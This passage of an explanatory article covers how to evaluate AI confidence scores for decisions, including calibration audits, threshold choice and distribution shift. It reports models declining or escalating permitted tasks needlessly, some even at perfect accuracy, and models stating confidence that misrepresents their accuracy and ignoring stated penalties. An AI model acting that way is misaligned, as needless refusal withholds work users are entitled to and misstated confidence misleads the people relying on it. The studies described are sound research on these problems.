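Users with the most to lose would have done badly by following the forecasts, because 23 of the 51 tornadoes came after a forecast of "no tornado". Anyone with a ratio below 0.0085 should have protected themselves in every period. The range also applies only to someone who would suffer from a tornado anywhere in a district, such as a relief service, because the chance that a tornado would hit a particular house was far lower than 28%.

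Finley's records were incomplete. He wrote that his more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts and that some reports had not arrived. If observers had missed ten tornadoes after forecasts of "no tornado", the lower end of the range would rise from 0.85% to 1.2%. An AI evaluation has the same weakness if its graders overlook errors, and the missed errors are most likely to affect users with the smallest ratios.

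### How many cases a small risk requires

If each answer has a risk p of being wrong, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who finds no errors in n cases can put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

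A user with a ratio of 0.001 therefore needs about 3,000 error-free cases before releasing answers without review. The cases have to resemble the answers the user wants to release, because 3,000 correct answers about common painkillers are weak evidence of accuracy on chemotherapy doses. If any of the answers are wrong, the user needs to test more cases.

| Errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Cases needed at a ratio of 0.01 | Cases needed at a ratio of 0.001 |
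|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The tester should fix the number of cases in advance, since extending a test until the system passes makes the upper limit on its risk too low. Safe systems will often fail the test. A system with a true risk of 0.05%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. A system would need a risk of about 0.0035% to have a 90% chance.

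This standard is arguably too strict for a user who only wants to minimise average loss. If the user initially considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the expected error rate after n cases without an error is 1/(n + 2), so about 1,000 such cases would justify release at a ratio of 0.001. A different starting belief would give a different number. The stricter standard places the burden of proof on the case for release, which seems right when a mistaken release could kill someone.

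At this ratio, 3,000 reviews cost as much as three errors. A clinic that already reviews every answer can collect the evidence without extra reviews, as long as its reviewers notice the errors. If they miss one error in five, the clinic needs about 3,750 cases with no errors found instead of 3,000.

### Coarse probabilities

A forecast also needs fine enough steps to separate very small risks. An ensemble of 50 weather forecasts gives probabilities only in steps of 2 percentage points. When none of the 50 shows the event, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its probability at about 6%, even if the forecasting model is perfect. That is little help to someone with a ratio of 0.005, who needs to know whether the probability is above 0.5%.

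Richardson (2001), in *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, found that sampling only ten or so forecasts makes the probabilities unreliable even when the underlying distribution is exactly right. For an extreme event that is hard to predict, users with small cost-loss ratios gained significantly when the ensemble grew from 50 to 100 members. In his later lecture on economic value, he found that for an event that happens 1% of the time, a group of users concentrated at small ratios could benefit from ensembles of several hundred members. The Brier skill score hardly reflects these gains, and for events with low predictability it barely improves beyond 30 to 50 members.

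Sampling a language model ten times has the same limitation. If all ten answers agree, the stated risk is zero, but the model might still give a different answer up to about 26% of the time. That figure doesn't account for the model repeating the same mistake.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number does not solve the problem. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values when it classified film reviews as positive or negative. It gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews and never went above 98%. A user with a ratio of 0.01 would have to review every answer, since the lowest stated risk was 2%.

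Even users with less demanding targets had little choice of threshold. One threshold sent 23.6% of the reviews to a person and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next, the first to reach 98%, sent 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced that share to 28.1% by using the probability the model gave to each digit instead of only the digits it printed, which produced 630 distinct values. But average ECE over four tests hardly changed, at 0.234 against 0.235. Many commercial services also do not provide digit probabilities.

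Uncertainty scores that take only a few values can also distort evaluations. Researchers often connect the results at the available thresholds with straight lines, which gives a method credit for settings that no user can choose. When Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the lines with steps, the method that measures agreement among four samples fell from first to last of five methods.

Larger models do the same. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six, and each used between 15 and 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Someone who believed that confidence would release all of those answers, however harmful an error might be, at a true risk of about 21%. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20. But the smallest nonzero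 risk on that scale is 5%, so it would not suit a user with a ratio of 0.001.

### An audit of decision models

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audited two *decision models*, which choose among options supplied by other software and return a probability for each. The two were Jev 1.13, a commercial model, and Laya, an open one. The main test used 2,000 voice assistant commands, each in Portuguese and English, with five possible meanings. They used half of the commands for calibration and the other half for the results below.

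| Model and language | Answers with confidence of at least 97% | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 819 | 6 | 0.73% |
| Jev, English | 862 | 5 | 0.58% |
| Laya trained on similar commands, Portuguese | 896 | 8 | 0.89% |

The stated risk for these answers was 3% or less, so the models were not overconfident about them as a group. A user with a ratio of 0.03 could release them all. At a ratio of 0.005, Jev's six errors in Portuguese would be as bad as 1,200 reviews, so reviewing all 819 answers would have been better. But six errors are too few to establish that this user should review such answers, because the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 1.6% and includes the user's threshold of 0.5%.

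Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so 100% can mean anything from 99.5% upwards. It gave 100% for 728 answers in Portuguese and 780 in English, and four were wrong in each language. An error rate near 0.5% is compatible with the rounding, but a user who reads 100% as no risk will release all of these answers without review. At a ratio of 0.001, where one error is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the four Portuguese errors would be as bad as 4,000 reviews.

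After recalibration, Laya's multilingual version was well calibrated over all the Portuguese commands, with an ECE of 0.045, but badly calibrated on commands about dates and times, with an ECE of 0.312. Brom and Weigang note that part of the difference comes from the upward bias of ECE in small samples. A gap this large would still be a reason to test time-related commands separately before letting the system book an appointment.

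They also tested ways to choose a confidence threshold. Suppose a company wants 99% of the answers it releases to be right. It could pick the lowest threshold at which 99% of the released answers were right in a test. This tends to select a threshold that did well in that test by chance, and its accuracy on new cases falls below the target roughly half the time.

A safer method, *Learn then Test*, starts at the highest confidence threshold that has enough cases. It checks whether so few errors would be unlikely if true accuracy were below the target. If so, it tries the next threshold down, and it stops at the first one that fails. When test and later cases were drawn from the same source, the simple method missed its target too often in 147 of 190 comparisons, and Learn then Test did so in none. However, Learn then Test leaves more answers to review. For Jev in Portuguese with a 99% target,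 it released an average of 338 answers per 1,000, compared with 848 for the simple method.

The audit also supports calibration in one respect. When an error was as bad as 100 reviews, the trained version of Laya had an average loss on new cases equal to 0.90 reviews per answer with a threshold fitted to the test data, compared with 0.59 with the usual threshold based on C/L. Few errors occur at high confidence, so a fitted threshold can depend on a handful of them, whereas the C/L rule relies on calibration across all the answers.

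### Judging forecasts only by disasters

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public, though the scientists were acquitted in 2015. If forecasters are judged only on the disasters that happen, their best strategy is to always predict one.

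For example, the table shows how Systems A and B score on only their 100 wrong answers. It also includes a system that assigns a 100% risk to every answer.

| System | Brier score on the 100 wrong answers | Brier score on all 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.076 |
| Always states 100% | 0 | 0.900 |

The useless system gets a perfect score when it is tested only on wrong answers, because the test leaves out its 900 false alarms. If a company investigates only harmful incidents and checks whether its AI system flagged them, it will reward its developers for building a system that flags everything.

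Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation in which one forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance and another, the "extremist", added a large amount to the same forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was much higher over all cases (6.96 against 0.67) but lower on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). This reversal disappeared when the outcomes were highly predictable, so it is mainly a danger where forecasting is hard.

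According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to mislead. System A is perfectly calibrated, but someone who examined only its errors would see an average stated risk of 10% for answers that were all wrong, and might conclude that it understates risk.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by selecting cases on something known beforehand, such as the stated risk or the type of question. The evaluator can also use a proper score that emphasises the extreme part of the scale without discarding ordinary outcomes. In the simulation, the extremist ranked last again under such scores. The interval score for a range of cost-loss ratios also gives weight to particular users while counting every case. These scores do not reduce the amount of data needed, and in most of the simulations they detected differences between forecasters no better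 than ordinary scores did. Incident reports are still the best source for learning how a failure happened, but they cannot show how often a warning would have been false.

### When the base rate or the questions change

All these tests assume that future cases will resemble past ones. Suppose System B starts getting harder questions and its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but it still flags 80% of wrong answers and 13.3% of right ones.

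| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among flagged answers (stated risk 60%) | 40% | 60% |
| Error rate among other answers (stated risk 1%) | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| ECE | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| Ratios at which the system has value | 0.025 to 0.4 | 0.055 to 0.6 |
| Value at a ratio of 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

ECE improves because the flagged answers happen to become perfectly calibrated, but the user at 0.04 goes from a clear gain to an equally large loss. The peak value is still 0.67 and the ROC area is unchanged, so neither would have revealed the loss.

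This kind of change is easy to correct for once somebody has measured the new error rate. The odds of an error have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, so the user multiplies the odds for each recalibrated risk by 2.25. This turns a risk of 2.5% into 5.5% and one of 40% into 60%. The correction works only if the system still flags the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers as before.

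A change in the mix of questions needs a different correction. If legal questions rise from 26% to 50% of the total, the evaluator can count each past legal question about 1.9 times and each of the others about 0.7 times. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states two conditions for this reweighting: error rates for a given kind of question must not have changed, and the old data must include every kind that now occurs. The second condition is needed because reweighting past questions provides no evidence about kinds that were not among them.

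### Evidence of failed transfers

Small changes to the input can make a threshold unreliable. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on clean text that should have kept the released answers at least 95% accurate, then added typing errors. The trained version of Laya missed the target in 11 of 12 noisy conditions, and Jev missed it in nine. Typing errors in 10% of the words lowered Laya's overall accuracy in Portuguese only from 97.3% to 94.4%. In a separate test, the researchers searched for the most damaging single typing error in each of 200 Portuguese commands. That error changed Laya's decision on 27.5% of them. Median confidence in the decisions that changed had been 99.99% before the errors were added.

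Changing the language had a similar effect. Jev's ECE was between 0.009 and 0.030 in the 51 other languages and regional variants tested, compared with 0.016 in US English. Yet a threshold chosen in US English met the 95% accuracy target in only eight of them. The released answers were 96.2% accurate in US English, so the threshold missed the target wherever accuracy fell by more than 1.2 points. ECE did not show this because it measures whether confidence matches accuracy, not whether accuracy meets a user's target.

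Recalibration works better under some changes than others. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) put the text of a Laya test into capital letters, which lowered accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the original text brought the ECE on the capitalized text back down to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized text brought it down to 0.116.

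A threshold set on one task can be too loose or too strict on another. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) set a 5% limit on how often a released part of a model's reasoning would contain an error. A threshold set on arithmetic exercises gave an error rate of 14.8% on school word problems, while one set on the word problems gave 5.1% on arithmetic. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on one group of open questions released no answers on another, which was safe but of no use to the user.

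In the worst cases, the ranking of answers by confidence fails along with the calibration. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, when biomedical questions became much harder. Recalibration cannot fix the ranking, so the user has to find another signal or review every answer.

Regular retesting helps but needs many labels. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of 9,000 commands in which new topics appeared partway through, and checked accuracy in each group of 500 commands after the change. With a fixed threshold, 94% of the groups fell below the 95% target. Choosing a new threshold for each group with Learn then Test reduced this to 37%, but people had to label 302 of every 1,000 commands. An automatic retraining system that needed 110 labels left 86% of the groups below the target, and typically didn't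 retrain until 1,924 commands after the change.

Monitoring is slower still when errors are rare. Suppose a company checks a random 5% of released answers and the true error rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. On average, the company will find its first error after 100 checks, by which time it has released 2,000 answers, about 20 of them wrong. One error in 100 checks isn't strong evidence of a change, since at least one would occur nearly 10% of the time at the old rate. Users with small ratios should therefore go back to reviewing everything when they know conditions have changed, for example after a model update, instead of waiting for errors to appear.

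### Harm without a track record

An evaluator cannot draw a value curve for a harm that has never happened. If the data contain no such events, the base-rate policy and a perfect forecast both have zero total loss, so relative value is zero divided by zero. The hit rate is also undefined. The evaluator can study near misses or simulated disasters, but must then argue that they resemble the real harm, and a value curve provides no evidence about that.

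Richardson notes that his results require the consequences to stay the same over time, but irreversible harm, such as a loss that bankrupts the user, changes them. Tiny risks also add up over many actions. An AI agent that takes a million independent actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. Under the rule of three, it would take three million actions without a catastrophe to put a 95% upper limit of one in a million on the risk per action.

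Worst-case rules choose an action without using the forecast probability. The strictest one picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the cost-loss table this always means taking the precaution, since C is smaller than L. A milder version minimises the largest possible regret, which is C for a needless precaution and L − C for a missed event, so it takes the precaution whenever C/L is below 0.5. Applied to every answer, these rules would make a clinic review everything and an AI agent ask permission to open a file. They make sense only for a short list of actions that could cause irreparable harm.

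A less extreme rule treats the upper limit of the risk as if it were the risk. After 1,000 relevant cases without an error, the limit is 0.3%, so users with ratios above 0.003 may release answers and the rest continue to review them. More evidence gradually permits more automation. For a harm with no relevant cases, the limit stays at 100%, so the rule requires the precaution.

Fixed limits on what an agent can do reduce the possible loss. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, a review costs £5, and a wrong payment could lose £50,000. The ratio of review cost to possible loss is 0.0001, and the company would need about 30,000 error-free payments before letting the agent work alone. If the bank blocks any payment above £500 without a person's approval, the ratio for the remaining payments is at least 0.01, and the company would need only about 300, a practical number to test. A delay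 during which someone can cancel a payment, or a backup that the agent cannot delete, also reduces the possible loss.

A limit has to hold whatever probability the model outputs, so something outside the model should enforce it. It also has to cover repeated errors. The company would need to limit the daily total as well as each payment, because 100 mistaken payments of £500 lose as much as one of £50,000. A limit restricts only the harms that somebody thought of. For example, a limit on payments would not stop the same agent from emailing customers' bank details to a stranger.

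## Checking whether models and people act on the probability

A value curve is calculated as if whoever receives a stated risk takes the precaution when the risk exceeds their cost-loss ratio. Often the AI model decides, by choosing whether to answer, abstain or hand over to a person. In other cases a person reads the stated risk and decides. *Realised value* is the relative value of the decisions the model or person actually makes. It can be far below potential value, and can be negative even when the stated risks are perfectly calibrated.

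### Models that know the penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher. Each prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models also had to state their confidence. A model that followed the threshold rule would answer at any confidence above 9% with the smallest penalty, but only above 99% with the largest. Abstention and stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

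The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The team then calculated what each model would have scored if software had applied the threshold rule to the model's stated confidence. They divided each score by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty, so that scores could be compared across penalties. These are averages for penalties of 10 or more.

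| Test and model | Average confidence | ECE | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 0.066 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
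| GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-mini | 86% | 0.089 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-nano | 68% | 0.089 | −0.274 | 0.000 |

A model that always abstains scores 0. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models scored below that, even under the rule. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0 because its confidence was so low that the rule made it abstain on almost every question.

The confidences on that test were also badly calibrated, so the result does not show good calibration going to waste. The GPQA results come closer to showing this. There the three models in the table had ECEs below 0.1, yet GPT-5-nano's decisions agreed with the rule in only 0.5% of cases. But even on GPQA the rule helped mostly by making models abstain, since no score rose more than 0.007 above zero. (The scale leaves little room at the top. With a penalty of 10, a model that answered everything correctly would score 0.09.)

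Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from the estimate that guides its decisions. The models they tested were also mostly small or cheap. Stronger models do respond to the stakes, though not enough. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them the confidence threshold above which answering would improve their expected score. All four abstained more as this threshold rose. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, stating the threshold raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero.

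Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in their rule, while Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. That might explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, but small models can ignore a stated threshold too.

### Abstaining because of the wording

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a 75% threshold, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But when Moon kept that line and raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. An evaluator who tried only one threshold could easily have mistaken the effect of the wording for caution about errors.

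To follow a threshold, a model needs the option to abstain and a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it must compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested the comparison separately by supplying the probability. For example, if the prompt said the model's answer had an 80% chance of being right, a model following the rule would give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means full compliance and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Better calibration alone would probably not help these models, because they barely used the probabilities they were given.

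Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on their own answers by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Although the models could compare two numbers in a prompt, they did not necessarily do so when one of the numbers was their own confidence.

Moon also used a check that doesn't require an answer key. If a model's confidence stays the same, it should not decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Across five thresholds, the models broke this rule on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions. Some reversals could come from noise, or from the threshold changing the model's confidence. A company could still run this check on its own questions before paying for the answers to be graded.

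### Hidden thresholds for handing over

If nobody says how bad each outcome would be, the model still has to decide how likely it must be to be right before it acts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured this threshold in eight models. The main tasks were to predict whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve loans, whether people would find comments toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, then chose to act on it or escalate it to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases, such as 91%. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

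This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. In cost-loss terms, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error were about as bad as two reviews, and GPT-5-nano as if an error were about as bad as 11 reviews. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, had thresholds above 100%, so the fitted line predicted escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen3.5 model had a threshold 25 points higher than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model's was 38 points lower.

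None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the prompts didn't specify how bad each kind of error would be. But a business that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would change its policy on errors, perhaps without knowing it.

The researchers also removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, at 80% against an actual 78%, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 on one group of comments. The exact gaps are uncertain because these estimates depend on the fitted lines, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

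DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, so the models should act only when their probability of being right is above 75%. They varied whether the models could reason at length and counted how often the models made the right decision given those costs.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
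| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes to improve much, while GPT-5-mini gained from each. The reasoning conditions used samples of only 50 scenarios, so small differences between them mean little. The measure also treats all wrong decisions alike. Acting at 74% accuracy produces an average loss 0.04 reviews greater than escalating, but at 50% accuracy the difference is one review. To measure realised value, an evaluator should add up these losses instead of counting mistakes.

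### Newer models

More recent models still differ in how readily they act, even when they distinguish risky tasks from safe ones about equally well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave agents some tasks they should carry out and others they should decline, then measured how well each model separated the two, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance. GPT-5.5 scored 1.78 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.73, but GPT-5.5 was much more inclined to act. Under the standard statistical model for such tests, the figures imply the following rates.

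| Model | Tasks it should decline and does | Tasks it should do but declines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 19% |

Which agent is better depends on how bad each kind of error is for the user and how common dangerous tasks are. With these rates and one dangerous task in ten, Opus 4.7 is better if a wrong action is at least seven times as bad as a needless refusal, and GPT-5.5 is better otherwise. Other models differed in the ability itself, which ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so changing their thresholds would not make them equivalent.

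A model's attitude to risk can also change with the amount at stake. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at the highest stakes. The researchers don't know why, but suggest the models may be copying human patterns in their training data.

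Many users are averse to large losses, so they may want a model to be more cautious when the stakes are high. But if a user has already raised the stated penalty for an error to reflect that aversion, the model's extra caution counts it twice. A threshold measured on low-stakes test cases also may not hold when an agent handles large payments.

### What people learn from a displayed probability

People have their own thresholds and biases, so the display that describes a system most accurately does not always help its users most. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. Participants saw the correct answer after each of their first 100 judgements and an AI's prediction after each of the next 100. They then took a test with no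 AI and no feedback.

The AI was right about 94% of the time. The researchers showed its output to three groups in different forms. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy and had a reliability error of 0.036. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, with an error of 0.005, and the third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

The people who had seen the badly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated themselves. Their reliability error fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, while the other two groups hardly changed. This is probably because novices started out far too certain, with nearly half of their answers at most 10% or at least 90%. The badly calibrated probabilities were more cautious, and close to what the novices' own ability justified. The recalibrated probabilities were rightly much more extreme, so they gave novices no reason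 to moderate their answers.

The participants did not learn which cells to be unsure about. Resolution improved slightly in the group with the cautious display, but not clearly more than in the other groups, and accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group. For users with evenly spread cost ratios who acted on the participants' probabilities, the better reliability would save about 0.01L per decision.

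Participants took the final test without the AI, so the experiment measured learning. It does not show that a miscalibrated display improves decisions made with the AI's help. The test took place in the same session, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Experts who are less overconfident than novices might learn nothing from the cautious display or become too cautious.

Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people can make more accurate decisions with an AI that exaggerates its certainty, because they trust it more, according to the summary in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people combine an AI's predictions with their own judgement best when its confidence is in line with theirs. Li and colleagues (2025) found that working with an AI had a lasting effect on people's confidence in themselves, moving it towards the AI's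 average confidence. This worsened the calibration of the majority, who were already overconfident. A company that displays exaggerated certainty could therefore improve its staff's decisions today but worsen their judgement when the system is unavailable.

### Ignored warnings

Reviewers may also skip warnings, which reduces realised value even if the probabilities are right. Suppose the users of System B check only a random subset of its 200 flagged answers and release the rest.

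| Cost-loss ratio | Value if users check all flagged answers | Three quarters | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The user at 0.05 has the most to lose. Without the system, this user would review all 1,000 answers. If they skip more than 29% of the flagged answers, the system leaves them worse off than reviewing everything would. This assumes that they really would have reviewed everything, but someone who skips warnings might well skip routine checks too.

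False alarms, which make up 60% of System B's flags, give people a reason to skip checking flagged answers. Roulston and Smith included this effect in their model of weather warnings, but how fast compliance falls depends on the users and has to be measured. An AI provider could log which flagged answers people open and how often they correct them, and could plant known errors to see whether reviewers still notice them after a long run of false alarms.

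Users are sometimes right to ignore a warning. If System B's users could recognise half of its false alarms at a glance, they would skip 60 reviews without missing any errors, and the value at a ratio of 0.1 would rise from 0.67 to 0.73. An evaluator should therefore look at the outcomes of ignored warnings as well as their number.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The most direct remedy for a model that ignores the consequences of its errors is to have it produce an answer and a probability, then use ordinary software to release the answer only if the probability meets a threshold. A user can change the threshold without retraining the model, and raising it can never release more answers. The software also applies the decision rule that a face-value curve assumes, so the curve describes what will happen as long as conditions stay the same.

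The rule still depends on accurate probabilities. In the study by Wang and colleagues, it slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score on GSM8K, from 0.434 to 0.425 over all penalties. The model got nearly all the problems right but stated an average confidence of only 81%, so the rule withheld correct answers.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies using Qwen3-14B and thresholds of 65% and 85%. At the 65% threshold, a right answer earned 0.35 points and a wrong one lost 0.65. At 85%, a right answer earned 0.15 and a wrong one lost 0.85. For the external rules, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true, took the probability from the relative probabilities of "True" and "False", and recalibrated it on 500 TriviaQA questions. They also trained a separate copy of the model, the *selector*, to predict whether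 an answer was right.

| Method | TriviaQA: questions answered | Answers wrong | Points per 100 questions | NQ-Open: questions answered | Answers wrong | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| External rule, raw probability | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.52 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −22.94 |
| External rule, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
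| External rule, trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Always abstain | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration accounts for most of the improvement over the raw probability. It turned the external rule's clear loss into a small gain, which strongly supports calibrating a probability before acting on it. The selector then improved the ranking of answers, raising the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852. This mattered most at the 85% threshold, where the recalibrated rule released two of the 2,000 answers, while the selector released about 21%, of which 11.3% were wrong.

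Terven and colleagues used all 8,000 of the selector's training examples to recalibrate the original probability, but the score did not improve, so more recalibration data could not have replaced the selector. The selector also kept its advantage on TriviaQA after they corrected the automatic grades for a sample of responses that a person had reviewed.

Every method lost points on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions absent from the training and recalibration data. The selector lost less than the recalibrated rule overall, but refusing every question would have scored better than either. Moon found a similar problem with an external rule calibrated on TriviaQA. When applied to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the rule scored below always abstaining at a 75% threshold. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the rule more cautious and caused no such loss. When Moon calibrated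 the rule on the same kind of questions as the test, it answered 46% of the test questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The rule therefore responded to the stakes, which the models themselves had not done.

Human reviews can supply the new labels needed when questions change. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers and uses each answer to correct the AI's later predictions and reset the threshold. Its statistical guarantee limits the chance that a final decision, whether by the AI or a person, is wrong. In tests on language, images, driving and robotics, the system needed 25% to 81% fewer human reviews than the alternatives.

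The guarantee assumes reviewers are always right. If they missed one error in five among System B's flagged answers, 16 errors would get through in every 1,000 decisions without counting towards the limit, and the system would learn from those answers as if they were correct. The limit also applies to the share of decisions that are wrong rather than how serious the errors are, so the user still has to work out what share is acceptable.

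### Training the decision

Training a model to apply the threshold itself is attractive when an agent makes many small choices that outside software can't easily intercept. This training has worked well for the arithmetic. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right decision in nearly every test, including those on the film task, which was not in its training data.

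Without the accuracy figure, the model made the right decision about 84% of the time in the two tasks tested. It usually made up an accuracy between 75% and 85%, then did the calculation correctly, so it had learned how to use a probability but still needed to be given a good one. The 84% overstates its ability, because when errors are penalized very heavily or very lightly relative to escalations, the right decision is the same for almost any plausible accuracy. When an error was penalized four times as heavily as an escalation, only 48% to 68% of decisions were right.

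Moon tried to teach the whole decision to OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model should answer more questions at lower thresholds, but at an untrained threshold of 30% it answered 17%, compared with 31% at 50%. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. However, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. A user who asked for shorter answers would have switched off most of the abstention without any warning. Training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at a threshold it had not seen than it would have by always abstaining, though Moon ran that test only once.

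Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, gave inconclusive results in the study by Terven and colleagues. They scored eight sampled responses to each question and rewarded those that beat the others in their group. If every response in a group attempts an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged. The model can learn about the penalty for an error only from groups in which some responses abstain. The researchers don't claim that this explains their results, but it is a reason to check how often a model abstains before training it this way. Their twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours, while three runs of the more successful selector took 1.9 hours.

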